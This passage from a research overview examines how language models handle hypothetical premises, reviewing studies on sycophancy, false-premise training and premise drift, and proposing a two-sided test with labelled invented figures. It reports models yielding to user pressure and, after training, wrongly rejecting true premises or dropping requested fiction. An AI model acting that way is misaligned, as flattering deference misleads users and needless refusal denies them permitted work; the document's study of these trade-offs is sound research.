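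The drift figures are shares of only the weak answers, and the researchers don't say how many answers were weak. If 80 of GPT-5.5's 220 answers had been weak, its drift figure of 14.5 percent would mean about 12 answers. The labels also miss any drift in answers that scored above 60.

A model can accept the premise and still get a low score. One question supposes that the United States had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The sample answer accepts this throughout but gets only 5 out of 10 on the criteria, mainly because it never explains what earlier change would have made such pilots possible. The IfQA results also suggest that these models can hold a premise long enough to give a short answer, but have trouble when they must work out a long chain of consequences.

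A prompting method called CausalCoT raised GPT-5.5's score slightly, to 67.25. The scoring looks fairly sound, since the six models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, and the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

Each WhatIfBench question stands alone, so the benchmark can't measure carryover. Developers could still run it before and after training a model to resist old premises, and a rise in premise drift would suggest that the training had also weakened the model's ability to follow wanted hypotheticals.

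### Training against sycophancy and false premises

No published study appears to have trained a model against sycophancy or false premises and then checked whether it still goes along with hypotheticals such as "Suppose the EU banned coffee." The best evidence concerns a related ability, changing an answer when someone supplies good evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models give up a correct answer when the user says, "I think the answer is [a wrong one]. Are you sure?" and how often they correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one reply in each pair it is shown. The table shows how both rates changed, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

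| What the training rewarded | Gave in to pressure | Corrected itself after a note | Corrected itself after the same note, presented as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping correct answers under pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Updating on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

On another part of the data, the model had corrected itself after a note about 80 percent of the time before training, so the loss in the first row is very large. The training would look like a success from the first column alone.

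This was one of the worst cases. Three of the four models became less likely to give in on all four datasets, but in 9 of those 12 model-dataset combinations the model also got worse at updating. A few of those losses were only one to three points. On another dataset, the same Llama model gave in less and updated more. Training on both goals at once helped, but the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of 16 combinations.

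*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was also reluctant to accept good corrections. Prompts that warned the models only about deferring to users lowered the rates for both users and trustworthy sources. A prompt can also overcorrect. *SWAY* (2026) reports that a plain instruction against sycophancy made Claude Haiku and Opus disagree with users more than they had without it.

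Training a model to reject false premises can also make it reject true ones. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, include about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and replies that reject those premises. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), the model also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding questions with true premises, reduced the problem.

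Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same pattern in methods that check a question's assumptions before answering. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 93.7 percent of the false assumptions in one test but only 76.3 percent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, the figures were 96 and 31 percent. The researchers estimated from 100 real chat questions that about 13 percent contain a false assumption, and weighted the scores accordingly:

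$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

$V_F$ is a method's score on questions with false assumptions, and $V_T$ is its score on the rest. On this measure, answering without any checking beat every other method.

Their explanation is that the fact-checking step is weak. But a perfect fact-checker would do no better with fiction, because the coffee ban is false and the user wants it anyway. The checker would need to detect that she is asking for a story.

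A model can avoid this trade-off in at least some settings. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The model wrongly refused 1.1 percent of 281 sound claims, while a comparison model trained on mismatched examples refused 91.1 percent. These claims are also about evidence, so it remains unknown whether similar training would leave a story intact.

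### A two-sided test

A test for the coffee story has to cover both kinds of question:

1. The researchers write a conversation that establishes a premise, such as the news story about the ban.
2. They end it in two ways. One copy ends with a sincere question: "I fly to Paris tomorrow, may I pack coffee?" The other ends with a question inside the frame: "In the story, what happens to a traveller with coffee in her bag?"
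3. They score each reply against its own correct answer. The first should say that she may bring coffee, and the second that officers will take it.
4. They run both copies with and without the remedy.

Both copies use the same premise, so a difference between the two scores can't come from one set of stories being easier. The premise has to make the two correct answers differ, so the researchers would learn nothing by asking whether Paris has an airport.

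Both questions also need a baseline. The sincere question can be compared with the clean baseline, and the question inside the frame with a single message that states the premise and asks the question. A third ending would ask the packing question first and then return to the story, since some remedies may fail only on the return.

Suppose the researchers write 100 questions of each kind, and that the model makes no mistakes at either baseline. The numbers are invented.

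| Result | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere questions answered from the story | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Story questions on which the model dropped the premise | 4 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| All wrong answers | 34 of 200 | 30 of 200 |

The remedy removes 83 percent of carryover but introduces almost as many errors of the other kind, so reporting only the first row would be misleading. The total number of errors barely changes, and a difference of 4 in 200 could easily be chance.

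Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If $s$ is the share of questions that are sincere, the error rates are:

$$E_{\text{without}} = 0.30\,s + 0.04\,(1-s), \qquad E_{\text{with}} = 0.05\,s + 0.25\,(1-s)$$

The two error rates are equal when $s$ is about 0.46. For a traveller who asks nine sincere questions for every story question, errors would fall from 27.4 to 7 percent. For a novelist who asks nine story questions for every sincere one, they would rise from 6.6 to 23 percent.

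The two errors also cause different amounts of trouble. In the earlier example about clarifying questions, a story answer to a sincere question caused the user 20 units of trouble, and a real-world answer to a story question caused 2. With those values, the remedy slightly helps even the novelist, reducing her trouble per 100 questions from about 67 units to 55. Her gain disappears if the first error is less than about 7.6 times as bad as the second. Researchers can't settle that ratio for every user, which is a good reason to publish both error rates and let readers apply their own weights.

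Another weakness of averaging the two sides is that software that always deletes the story would score 50 percent, as would a model that never leaves it. Researchers can expose these shortcuts by counting a premise as passed only if the model answers both of its questions correctly, since each shortcut would then score zero.

### Forgetting, refusing and reasoning badly

Both the 25 dropped premises in the example and a wrong answer that keeps the premise could have several causes. Suppose the user asks, "In the story, what do Paris cafés serve at breakfast?"

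| Failure | Example of a reply | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the premise | "Espresso and croissants." | Ask again with the ban stated in the same message; the answer improves |
| Refusing the premise | "The EU has not banned coffee, so they serve it as usual." | Read the reply for objections, and check whether they persist when the request is plainly fictional |
| Poor hypothetical reasoning | "Espresso, now that they import the beans through Italy." | State the ban and the question together; the model keeps the ban but still gets the consequences wrong |

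The third reply accounts for the ban but overlooks that Italy is also in the EU. WhatIfBench mostly measures this kind of failure, and ChronoScope mostly measures the first kind. Neither was designed to count refusals.

Forgetting can be hard to distinguish from a fourth possibility, that the model has the premise in its context but falls back on what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) argues that training for factual accuracy makes this more likely because it rewards consistency with memorized facts. Asking the model to state the story's rules before it answers would help distinguish the two, since a model that states the ban correctly but still includes espresso in its answer hasn't lost the premise.

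These failures need different repairs. If software has hidden the story at the wrong moment, restoring the text should bring back the fictional coffee ban. If training has taught the model to dispute false statements, the minister in the story will still remind readers that coffee is legal, even when the model can see the full text. A model that reasons badly about the ban would have done so before anyone applied a remedy, so its errors belong in the baseline and shouldn't count against the remedy.
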